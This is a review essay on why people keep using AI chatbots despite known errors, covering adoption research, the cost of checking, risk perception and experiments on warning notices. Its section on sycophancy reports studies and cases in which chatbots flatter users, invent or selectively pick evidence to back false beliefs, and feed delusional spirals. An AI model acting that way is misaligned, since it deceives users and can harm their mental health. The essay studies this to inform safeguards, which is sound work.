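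Distrust of AI can also have little to do with accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues found that people were more sceptical about AI's safety, security and social effects than about its technical ability to give helpful answers. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 used chatbots the most and were also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. A student who worries about jobs and privacy has no particular reason to doubt a reference that a chatbot gives her.

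### Usefulness against risk

Research on why people adopt technology suggests that it is not strange for the third of users who distrust the answers to keep using AI. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989), the information-systems researcher Fred Davis tested two beliefs that might explain why people take up a computer program: perceived usefulness, the belief that the program will improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use, the belief that it will take little effort. These beliefs are the core of the technology acceptance model.

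Davis asked 112 IBM employees about an email system and a text editor. Their use of these programs correlated at 0.63 with perceived usefulness and at 0.45 with perceived ease of use (1 would be a perfect match). Among 40 business students who tried two graphics programs, expected use correlated at 0.85 with perceived usefulness and at 0.59 with perceived ease of use. Once Davis took usefulness into account, ease of use added little. He concluded that people will put up with a difficult program if it does something they badly need.

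Neither belief is about errors. In this model, a hallucination discourages use only to the extent that it makes the tool seem less useful, and a tool that drafts a good letter in ten seconds can still seem very useful even if it invents a few references. Featherman and Pavlou (2003) added perceived risk to the model in a study of online services. They found that fear that a service would not perform properly put people off more than fear of other risks. But people also saw less risk in services they found easy to use, and few programs are easier to use than one that takes instructions in plain English.

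For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (2026), Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha observed 16 academic researchers, mostly doctoral students, as each thought aloud while spending half an hour on a real task with a chatbot of their choice. The participants did not know that the study was about verification. Nine said that they did not trust language models but used them because they were useful.

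Distrust did affect how the participants worked. Researchers looking for literature checked the suggested sources closely, and several looked up each new reference because they had been given invented ones before. Others put off checking until they needed a fact for a paper or thesis. Six noticed inaccuracies and let them stand. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of a model but ignored the error because it "kind of doesn't matter". That participant did check what the summary said about a dataset, which was the point of the task. These people knew the tool made errors, kept using it and checked its output selectively, but a sample of 16 volunteers from university mailing lists is too small and selective to show how common this is.

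Employers also encourage people to use AI. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) merged the technology acceptance model with seven rivals and found that the opinions of bosses and colleagues affected people's intentions to use a technology mainly where use was compulsory. AI is now close to compulsory in some offices. Gillespie and colleagues found that, among employees whose organisations use AI, 54% in advanced economies and 73% in emerging ones said their workplace encouraged its use. Of the employees who use AI, 48% worried about being left behind if they did not. Employees who felt more strain at work also reported more complacent use, with a modest correlation of 0.31. These employees have to weigh news of AI failures against pressure from managers to finish their work.

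The same survey fits poorly with the simplest version of Davis's theory. In a statistical model of how often employees use AI, the benefits they had seen from it at work had a coefficient of only 0.09, compared with 0.23 for their employer's AI strategy, culture and support, and 0.46 for their own knowledge of AI and skill with it. However, Gillespie and colleagues asked about effects in the workplace as a whole, whereas Davis asked what a program would do for the person using it. Employees who had seen negative effects at work, such as stress, extra work and privacy risks, used AI almost as much as anyone else (a coefficient of −0.05) and were barely more likely to engage with it critically, which includes checking its output (0.06).

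Advertisements also promote AI as useful, and some have contained visible errors. In early 2025, Google ran an advertisement in which a Wisconsin cheese seller used its Gemini model to write a product description. The description included the false claim that Gouda makes up 50% to 60% of the world's cheese consumption. After viewers objected, Google removed the figure and kept the advertisement. Both versions showed viewers that Gemini could write product descriptions for them.

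### The error that happens to other people

A user can believe news reports about AI hallucinations and still think that other people are the ones at risk. Psychologists call this comparative optimism. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were less likely to experience the bad events and more likely to experience the good ones. Any one student could have been right, but the students couldn't on average have been at less risk than their classmates.

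The bias was stronger for bad events that students thought they could control, and for those where they could picture a typical victim unlike themselves. Invented citations fit both conditions. Anyone can look up a reference, so the risk feels controllable, and news stories present a careless lawyer as the typical victim. Stories that emphasize the lawyer's carelessness may therefore reassure readers who consider themselves careful.

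W. Phillips Davison (1983) proposed a related idea, the third-person effect, in which people expect a persuasive message to influence others more than themselves. He supported it with four small, informal experiments. If the effect applies to chatbots, a user would expect a confident wrong answer to fool her colleagues but not her. She might then welcome a warning notice as something other people need.

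Several surveys of AI have found a gap of this kind:

| Source | About others or society | About oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, employees who use AI | 63% have seen or heard of others using it inappropriately | 47% have used it in ways that could be considered inappropriate |
| Gillespie and colleagues, students who use AI | 84% | 56% |
| AP-NORC, next 10 years | 52% expect AI to hurt society | 26% expect it to hurt them personally |
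| Gottfried and colleagues, next 20 years | 40% expect a negative effect on society | 31% expect a negative effect on themselves |

Quinnipiac's March poll found the largest difference between people's expectations for jobs overall and their worries about their own. According to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of those with jobs worried that it could make their own obsolete.

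All of this fits comparative optimism, but it is weak evidence. If one person in a team of ten pastes confidential data into a chatbot and the other nine hear about it, nine people will truthfully report someone else's misuse and one will report their own. A retired nurse may expect AI to destroy jobs but has no job to lose. Also, none of these questions is about false answers. To test for comparative optimism properly, researchers would ask users how likely they and the average user are to accept an invented reference in the coming month, then count how many each user accepts.

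### When seeing an error does drive people away

Some well-known experiments found, by contrast, that people were intolerant of algorithms' errors. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people make forecasts, such as how well applicants would do at a business school. Some participants first saw a statistical model make forecasts and learned how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether to tie a cash bonus to the model's forecasts or to a human's. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human, and they forgave people's errors more readily than the model's.

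Later studies narrowed the finding. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Their participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) likewise found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, participants turned away from a computer more than from a person. Together, the studies suggest that people start out willing to listen to an algorithm but lose confidence when they see it err.

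If people reacted to chatbot errors as they did to those forecasting models' errors, the 56% of YouGov's fact-finders who have seen a hallucination should be giving up on chatbots. Several differences may explain why so many are not. Dietvorst's participants learned the right answer after every forecast, so they couldn't miss an error, whereas chatbot users have to find errors themselves. The participants could also switch to a human forecast without extra work, while someone who gives up a chatbot has to write the letter or search the literature on her own. Finally, chatbots do many tasks, unlike a forecasting model, and one that invents references may still be good at shortening emails, so its user can stop asking for references and keep using it for emails.

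In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can rewrite any part of an answer, and this control may keep them using the tool after an error. It improves the result only if they change the parts that are wrong.

Publicized failures usually involve a tool someone else uses, so it also matters whether distrust spreads from one system to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this question, with 3,724 participants. Participants read about an algorithm or an official making a mistake in a public service, such as the handling of welfare benefits, and then judged how likely another algorithm or official was to fail in the same way. They generalised more from the algorithm's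 mistake, because they saw AI systems as more alike than people are.

Longoni's finding may not mean that a scandal about ChatGPT damages every chatbot, because the participants were judging decisions made by governments and had no favourite tool to defend. The State Farm lawyer, by contrast, had a reason to think her AI product was different, because she believed it checked citations itself. The fall in AP-NORC's count of doubters also suggests that any spillover has not built up among the public, although the count might have fallen further without the bad press.

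Distrust does seem to keep some people away from AI, particularly for news. Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) describes a May 2026 Gallup poll in which 57% of US adults said they did not use AI for news at all. The Reuters Institute found that chatbots were more popular for news in countries where people trusted them more. In Pew's survey, most people who don't use chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as a reason, though lack of interest was the most common major reason.

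F-Secure asked non-users directly about bad publicity. Of 280 non-users, 42.9% said they didn't trust chatbots and 23.6% mentioned wrong information, but only 9.3% said they had heard negative things. People are poor judges of where their opinions come from, so publicity may also have contributed to the distrust and the concern about wrong information. Its clearest effect may therefore be on people who never became users, who don't appear in lists of court cases.

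### What self-reports cannot show

People tend to give answers that make them look good. Gillespie and colleagues warn that even their anonymous survey may understate careless use for this reason. The same tendency would inflate the share of people who say they verify AI output. The Reuters Institute gives a similar warning about its figures on how often people click through to original news stories. According to Press Gazette, 42% of people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through.

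People also check answers in very different ways. About one in five of the people in F-Secure's survey who check an answer do it by asking the same chatbot again, and 35.3% of users have used AI to fact-check AI. In a survey that measures only how often people check, someone who asks ChatGPT "are you sure?" would count the same as someone who reads the original study.

Surveys can't record errors that users miss. One of the researchers in Visani Scozzi's study opened a paper that an AI search tool had wrongly labelled a systematic review, believed the label, and discarded the paper because he didn't want reviews. In a survey, he would have reported that he checked the source and found no error.

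A single survey can't separate cause from effect. Among people in YouGov's data who used chatbots to find facts, 21% of those who often encountered hallucinations rated their trust in chatbots at 6 out of 10 or higher, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never did. Seeing errors may have lowered people's trust, or distrustful people may have looked harder and found more. None of these pollsters followed the same users before and after a widely reported failure, so the surveys can't show how many began checking answers because of what they had read.

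## Why an informed user may carry on as before

A sensible, well-informed person can know that chatbots make mistakes and still use an answer unchecked, though some people who do this are careless. Checking may take more time and effort than it is likely to save. She may give more weight to months of good answers than to a news story. She may also fully understand a failure mode and still not notice when she runs into it.

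### When a check costs more than it saves

Checking an answer is worthwhile only if

chance of an error × loss if it goes unnoticed × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check

Suppose a chatbot gives a consultant a market figure that has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a wrong figure would cost her $5,000. An hour of checking would catch 90% of errors, but she could bill that hour at $300 instead. The check would save her $90 on average (2% × $5,000 × 0.9), so she is better off using the figure unchecked. If a wrong figure would cost her $50,000, the same hour would save $900 on average, and she should check. Checking breaks even when a wrong figure would cost about $16,700.

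| | Chance of error | Loss if missed | Chance the check finds it | Average saving | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour's check | 2% | $5,000 | 90% | $90 | $300 |
| Higher stakes | 2% | $50,000 | 90% | $900 | $300 |
| Less reliable tool | 10% | $5,000 | 90% | $450 | $300 |
| Five-minute lookup | 2% | $5,000 | 50% | $50 | $25 |

A five-minute lookup is worth doing even if it misses half of the errors. The time and effort of checking can therefore explain why a busy lawyer doesn't reread every case he cites, but it poorly explains why he doesn't confirm that the cases exist. The explanation is weakest for the Alabama lawyer, because his opponents had just shown him that his citations were unreliable.

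Checking an AI's answers is much harder for some users than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that it takes longer where internet connections are unreliable, mobile data is expensive, journals are behind paywalls and local reference sources are scarce. Users also have to correct any errors they find. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation in which users can accept an answer, verify it or do the task alone, counts this work as part of verifying. If checking and correcting take as long as doing the task alone, a user who verifies every answer saves no time by using the AI.

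*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) makes a similar argument about computer security. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that users were right to reject much of the security advice they received because following it would burden them more than the attacks did. Experts had complained that lazy users chose weak passwords and ignored warnings.

One of Herley's examples is phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Experts taught people to spot these sites by reading web addresses closely. Herley estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim lost ten hours sorting out the mess, which averages about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Reading web addresses for one minute a day would take a user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as the habit would save her on average, even if it protected her completely.

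Herley thought experts made this mistake because they treated users' time as free and judged the benefit of their advice by the worst that could happen, whereas users responded to what usually happened. For instance, browsers warned people when they could not confirm a website's identity. Nearly all of these warnings were false alarms, and Herley found no evidence that one had ever prevented harm. But he admitted that there was little data on how often most attacks succeeded, and he told readers not to take the paper as encouragement to ignore security advice.

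Chatbot errors are much more common than successful phishing. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 56% of employees who use AI said that it had led them to make mistakes at work. Some checking is therefore easier to justify than reading every web address, but the same isn't true of checking every answer, which would take about 120 hours a year for someone who asks ten questions a day and spends two minutes checking each answer. Herley recommended ranking security advice by importance and aiming it at the people most at risk. The equivalent for chatbots is a warning that tells users which answers are worth checking.

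Herley's users had even less reason to be careful because other people bore most of their losses. American banks generally refunded stolen money, and federal rules capped a customer's liability at $50 if she reported the theft within two days, even if she had been negligent. Society as a whole also gained little from the advice. Phishing cost Americans about $60 million a year in direct losses, including the banks' share, while a minute a day of every online adult's time was worth $15.9 billion a year.

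An invented citation in court is different because it can cause large losses for other people. The client may lose the case, the opponent has to search for decisions that don't exist, and the judge loses time. Suppose the consultant's wrong figure would cost everyone a total of $50,000, of which she would bear only $5,000. She would skip the check because it costs $300 and would save her only $90, although it would save everyone together $900. Publicity about errors would not change this calculation, so skipping the check would still make sense for her despite the overall harm.

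Penalties can move some of the loss back to the person who could have checked. They would have to add about $11,700 to the average cost of a missed error to make an hour's check worthwhile for someone in the consultant's position. If courts noticed one error in five, each penalty would have to be about $58,000. The median penalty for lawyers on Charlotin's list was $3,000.

So far, the consultant has known that the chance of an error was 2%, but real users don't know their tool's error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of how long workers should spend checking AI drafts, emphasizes that they can learn this rate only by checking some of the tool's work. A user who has stopped checking won't find out that a new version is worse or that she has started asking harder questions, so even if she was right to stop, she may need to start again six months later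 and not know it.

*Counting the Bandages* also predicts that better AI may not reduce how many errors get through. Suppose each ten minutes of checking halves the chance that a draft still contains an error, and a worker stops once that chance reaches 2% because another ten minutes isn't worth it. If 8% of drafts start with an error, she checks each one for 20 minutes. If a better model cuts the rate to 4%, she checks for ten. Either way, 2% of her finished drafts contain an error, and only a model with a rate below 2% would improve on that.

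Making the answers easier to check works better. If the worker could do the same checking in half the time, for instance because the AI linked every claim to its source, she would keep checking until the chance of an error fell to 1%. Starting from 8%, that would take her 15 minutes instead of 20, and half as many errors would get through. *Counting the Bandages* tests other predictions of its model, but on AI reviewers rather than people. Experiments, some of which use feedback and cash rewards, are needed to test whether people weigh checking time against the stakes in this way. If they do, errors could persist among people who know about them and use better tools every year.

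### Good experience against a bad report

If a chatbot fails on 1% of a person's questions, she has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 questions without a failure (0.99⁵⁰). She would need to ask about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one. If she notices only half of the failures, her chance of seeing none in 50 questions rises to 78%. At a failure rate of 10%, almost everyone would encounter a failure within 50 questions.

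An unbroken run of good answers is strong evidence against a high failure rate but weak evidence against a low one. Suppose a user initially thinks her chatbot is equally likely to fail once in 100 questions or once in 1,000. After 50 good answers, she should put the chance of the lower rate at 61%. That gives her little reason to dismiss what she has read about failures, but people often give their own experience more weight than this calculation supports.

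Psychologists have studied the difference between reading about a risk and experiencing it. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others could press two buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one to play for real money.

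One pair offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had tried the buttons. Across the six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The students who had read about a rare outcome acted as if it were more likely than it was, while those who had learned from experience acted as if it were less likely. Researchers call this difference the description–experience gap.

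Much of the gap came from small samples. The typical student pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total before choosing. In the gamble with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students had seen the loss less often than the odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. The 12 made a reasonable choice, since the gamble had looked good when they tried it.

In 2018 Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that a gap remained even when people had seen the outcomes about as often as the odds implied. The students in the 2004 study were also swayed by recent events, and a rare outcome is unlikely to be recent. The second half of their button presses predicted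 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

The average gap is also smaller than in the 2004 study. Hertwig and Wulff's *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk* reports an average of 18.7 percentage points when people choose between a risky option and a safe one, and 7 points when both options are risky. A chatbot and a colleague both make mistakes, so the smaller figure may be the better guide for someone deciding which to ask.

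The gap could help explain why, in NORC's poll, people who never use AI trust its information much less than daily users do. Someone who has never used a chatbot knows about its errors only from descriptions, while a daily user has seen hundreds of mostly good answers. But people who trusted AI from the start were also more likely to become daily users.

Most chatbot users have read about failures and have also had plenty of good answers. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, tested whether it matters if a warning comes before or after good experiences. Participants pressed one of two buttons 100 times. The safe button always paid 10 cents. The risky one paid 13 cents, but each press carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Before starting, some participants read a warning that gave these odds. Others read it after 50 presses, along with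 a statement that the risk had been there from the start.

In the clearest version, 67 people saw after every press what both buttons would have paid. Both groups had therefore seen the same payments by the halfway point, when the second group read the warning that the first had read at the start. Over the remaining 50 presses, the group warned at the start chose the risky button 53% of the time, and the group warned halfway through chose it 80% of the time. The order in which people saw the warning and the payments should make no difference to an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises every probability exactly as the mathematics requires.

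In that version and an earlier one, Barron and colleagues had to leave out the few participants who hit the $15 loss. They then reran the experiment with 46 people and revealed losses only at the end, so that they could count everyone. The figures were 46% for the early warning and 71% for the late one. In the earliest version, in which people saw only what their own button paid, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

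Part of the effect was habit. People tended to repeat their earlier choices, and those who hadn't yet seen a warning had mostly been pressing the risky button. But Barron and colleagues estimated that habits from the first half accounted for only 10% to 30% of the difference. The rest came from people giving a warning more weight when they received it before they started choosing.

An early warning had no such advantage in another version, where 60 participants spent the first half, 50 rounds, only watching the payments. Whether they read the warning before or after watching made no significant difference, and even those who read it first chose the risky button 77% of the time. Someone who read about *Mata* in 2023, watched colleagues use AI without trouble for two years and then tried it herself is in much the same position. If the finding applies to chatbots, a warning should work best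 just before someone first uses the tool, and a news story will reach few people at that moment.

The people who ignored the late warning in Barron and colleagues' study may not have been making a mistake. The risky button paid 11.5 cents a press on average, more than the safe one. But when 25 other people read all the odds and chose one button for 100 presses, only 28% chose the risky one. The early warning therefore brought people closer to what most would choose with full information. Unlike with the buttons, chatbot users seldom know the odds and can easily miss a loss.

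Barron and colleagues suggest that the same thing happened when the American record industry sued 261 people for sharing music online in 2003. Downloading fell by 14%, but the average number of files per user rose from 59 to 63, which suggests that light users were deterred more than heavy ones. The heavy users had downloaded safely for years, though they may also have cared more about music. If lawyers respond to sanctions the same way, the publicity will mostly deter those who rarely use AI.

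Bad experiences can also make people more cautious. Some of the researchers in Visani Scozzi's study looked up every new reference because chatbots had given them invented ones before. Hertwig and Wulff call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. But the caution can fade. They cite a study in which drivers who had been in a severe crash were much less likely to speed for about two months, and suggest that drivers return to their old habits as safe trips accumulate. A lawyer caught citing a fake case might likewise check everything for a while, then stop after a few months of finding nothing wrong.

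### Knowing about flattery without recognising it

Sycophancy is hard to detect partly because an honest adviser also agrees with people when they are right. Suppose a user expects an honest adviser to agree with her eight times in ten and a flatterer to agree every time. If the chatbot agrees with her once, the odds that it is a flatterer rise by a factor of only 1.25. Agreement will seem even less suspicious if she is surer of her opinion.

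In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether knowing about sycophancy protects people from it. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 such cases.

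The model concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. She chooses it at random in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 70% sure of the false answer, she has a 70% chance of stating it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
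3. The chatbot tells her about one of them. With probability π, its reply is sycophantic, meaning that it makes whichever claim, true or invented, best supports the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

The user starts by thinking both answers are equally likely. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which she became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point.

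A naive user, who assumes that every reply is impartial, multiplies her odds by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%) in favour of whichever answer the reply supports. To become 99% sure of the false answer, she needs to hear 12 more claims for it than against it (1.5¹² is about 130). An impartial chatbot has less than a 1% chance of giving the false answer such a lead, because most of the evidence supports the truth. A sycophantic chatbot can set off a feedback loop, in which a user who leans towards the false answer states it more often, hears more in its favour and leans further.

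Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and revises her estimate during the conversation. If the chatbot agrees with her suspiciously often, she gives its claims less weight. The team also paired each user with a second chatbot, which can flatter only by choosing which true evidence to mention. The table compares each combination with the baseline, an impartial chatbot (π = 0).

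| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that can invent evidence | False certainty above the baseline at every π from 0.1 up, reaching half of conversations at π = 1 | Much lower than for the naive user at every π, but above the baseline from 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Chatbot that can only select true evidence | Less common than with invented evidence, but still above the baseline from 0.1 up | Lower than for the naive user, but above the baseline from 0.2 up |

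With a chatbot that can invent evidence, the informed user's risk starts to fall once π reaches 0.6, because flattery that frequent is easy to spot. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous because it replies honestly often enough to keep some of her trust. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in leading models. They treat the figure as a rough estimate, but it would put some of those models at the edge of the dangerous range.

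Limiting the chatbot to true statements helps the naive user, but the chatbot can still flatter her. When she states the false answer, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it, so a sycophantic chatbot can usually support her without inventing evidence. For the informed user, selective truth is more dangerous than invention. Chandra and colleagues think this is because it is harder to detect.

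Someone who knows exactly how a chatbot works can still be misled by it. Economists have a similar result, called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. A prosecutor chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and reports the results truthfully. The judge knows all this, but not which of the flagged defendants are innocent, because the test leaves that information out. Each flagged defendant is still as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60.

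In Chandra and colleagues' model, however, awareness removes most of the danger. If the informed user's picture of the chatbot is right, she should be wrong no more than about 1% of the time when she is 99% sure of something. So when the chatbot can be anything from completely honest to completely sycophantic, she will become 99% sure of the false answer in no more than about 1% of conversations on average. For the naive user, the figure can be as high as 50%. Chandra and colleagues rightly conclude that awareness isn't a complete cure, and they point out that even a small risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

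Real awareness campaigns would almost certainly achieve less. The informed user knows the chatbot's exact method, remembers every reply and recalculates two sets of probabilities after each one, whereas someone who has read a newspaper article knows only that chatbots tend to flatter people. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were being sycophantic but kept spiralling. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery took it less seriously, while others thought the flattery was justified or even liked it.

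Records of real conversations also suggest that frequent flattery doesn't always put people on their guard. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. In Chandra's model, an informed user would probably have noticed flattery that frequent and discounted it. But the 80% figure doesn't measure π, because an honest reply can also contain praise. Moore and colleagues also chose these logs because the people had come to harm, so they contain no conversations in which someone noticed the flattery and stopped.

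Chandra and colleagues chose the strength of the evidence and the 99% threshold somewhat arbitrarily, but they report that different values change how often the user is misled without changing the overall pattern. Other assumptions make the model's chatbot more dangerous than a real one, because the user can't end the conversation and everything she learns about the question comes from the chatbot. A real person worried about vaccines can ask a doctor, search for a study or talk to a friend who disagrees with her.

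A rough extension of the model suggests how much an outside source would help. Suppose π is 0.5 and a naive user is already nearly sure of the false answer. Half of the replies then support it automatically, while the other half favour the truth only slightly. If she also heard one impartial piece of outside evidence after every reply, her belief would still move towards the false answer on average. She would need three pieces per reply to start moving back towards the truth. A user who had learned to ignore the chatbot on this question would move towards the truth with any steady supply of outside evidence. Awareness and outside sources therefore work best together, and warnings about sycophancy would be more useful if they included advice to ask someone else. Developers could also reduce sycophancy, which would protect users who had never heard of it.

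## Experiments on warnings about AI errors

Surveys and mathematical models can suggest how a warning might affect people, and randomised experiments can test whether it does. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for a task, some of which tested warnings. They concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Targeted warnings looked more promising, though few researchers had tested them.

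Blanchard and colleagues found that all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. This makes it hard to tell whether a warning failed because people never doubted the answer or because they doubted it but didn't check.

Researchers can learn more by watching people work than by recording only their final answers. In one reviewed study, Liu and colleagues inserted false statements into an AI model's answers while 77 people used it to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. The people who accepted the most false statements tended to paste in whole paragraphs and keep going back to the model. They also accepted some false statements after hesitating over them, and their final answers alone would not have shown that hesitation.

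### A line beside the answer

ChatGPT shows its users the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then received feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, which always favoured the other diagnosis and explained why. Only some students saw the notice, which was displayed prominently with the feedback. Students could then change their answers, and they switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

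The title overstates the certainty of the result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, which is compatible with a warning that cuts switching from 15% to about 8% or raises it to about 32%.

The students also relied on the AI so little that a warning could hardly have reduced their reliance further. They gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.15, on a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average in earlier research was 0.30. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already thought so little of ChatGPT as an adviser that another caution made no difference.

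The experiment also could not show whether the students relied on the AI appropriately. Kıyak and colleagues had deliberately written ambiguous cases with signs of both diagnoses, so neither changing nor keeping a diagnosis was clearly a mistake. The notice may have affected how students thought. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the unwarned students, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

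Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used questions with definite answers in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They recruited 400 Americans online and asked each of them to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered on their own, saw advice from the model GPT-4o and then answered again. About half of the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong.

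One group saw a disclaimer after each piece of advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A second group saw the advice with the model's least certain words highlighted. A third group saw the AI's reasoning without its final answer. The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when the AI's advice differed from their first answer.

| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio of the two |
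|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed bad advice as often as good. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). With the other two measures, people followed less bad advice but also less good advice, though the latter drop could have been due to chance.

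The evidence that the disclaimer worked is encouraging but weak. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio in any of Bo and colleagues' three analyses of the jar task. Across both tasks, they made 12 comparisons with the plain-advice group's ratio. If none of the interventions had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 39% chance of at least one result as strong as the disclaimer's. The disclaimer group also didn't answer significantly more questions correctly.

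Bo and colleagues had asked people not to use outside sources, so the only way to follow the disclaimer's instruction to verify an answer was to think about it again. People who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't.

The high error rate also makes caution look more useful than it would be with a better tool. Suppose highlighting has the effects in the table, and a user receives 100 pieces of advice that contradict her first answer. If 50 are wrong, highlighting stops her from following 9 wrong pieces and 7 good ones. If only 10 are wrong, it stops her from following about 2 wrong pieces and about 13 good ones. A measure that makes people more cautious overall can therefore help them in an experiment but harm them at work, if the tool they use there makes fewer errors.

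### Less trust, much the same influence

One-line notices may have weak effects only because they don't explain what goes wrong. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested both a short notice and a longer explanation. In the first experiment, 603 US adults read an article. Most read a one-sided case, written with ChatGPT, for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. A control group read about a retired radio host. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with statements about such tax cuts and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

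The one-sided article changed readers' opinions, with no significant difference between a ChatGPT byline and a human one. Adding ChatGPT's own notice after the article had no significant effect on trust or opinions. Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and make false claims. They trusted AI less, but the article influenced them about as much as it did people who hadn't read the passage.

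The second experiment, with 620 people, added invented evidence to the article, such as a non-existent professor's finding that tax incentives had raised innovation by 30%. The passage was also longer, at 301 words, and explained that AI tools can make up statistics, quotations and experts. Its readers therefore learned what to look for only minutes before reading the article.

Their trust in AI fell again. The article also influenced them slightly less, but the reduction was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.071). This is weaker evidence of failure than the first experiment, because the passage may have had a small effect. A third approach was to tell people after they read the article that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading, and to outline the main criticisms of the theory. This correction reduced the article's influence, though not by significantly more than the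 passage had. Only people who received both the passage and the correction had opinions statistically indistinguishable from the control group's.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who read only the passage became suspicious but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. That is plausible, but they measured opinions about economic policy. A reader could dismiss the invented professor and still favour tax cuts for other reasons. Those opinions also don't show whether anyone tried to look the professor up.

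Other research suggests that attitudes to AI do matter. Scientific American describes a study in which people classified images using guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI did worse. But people with different attitudes may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they worked. Spearing and colleagues provide better evidence on warnings because they assigned the passage at random.

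### When general warnings helped

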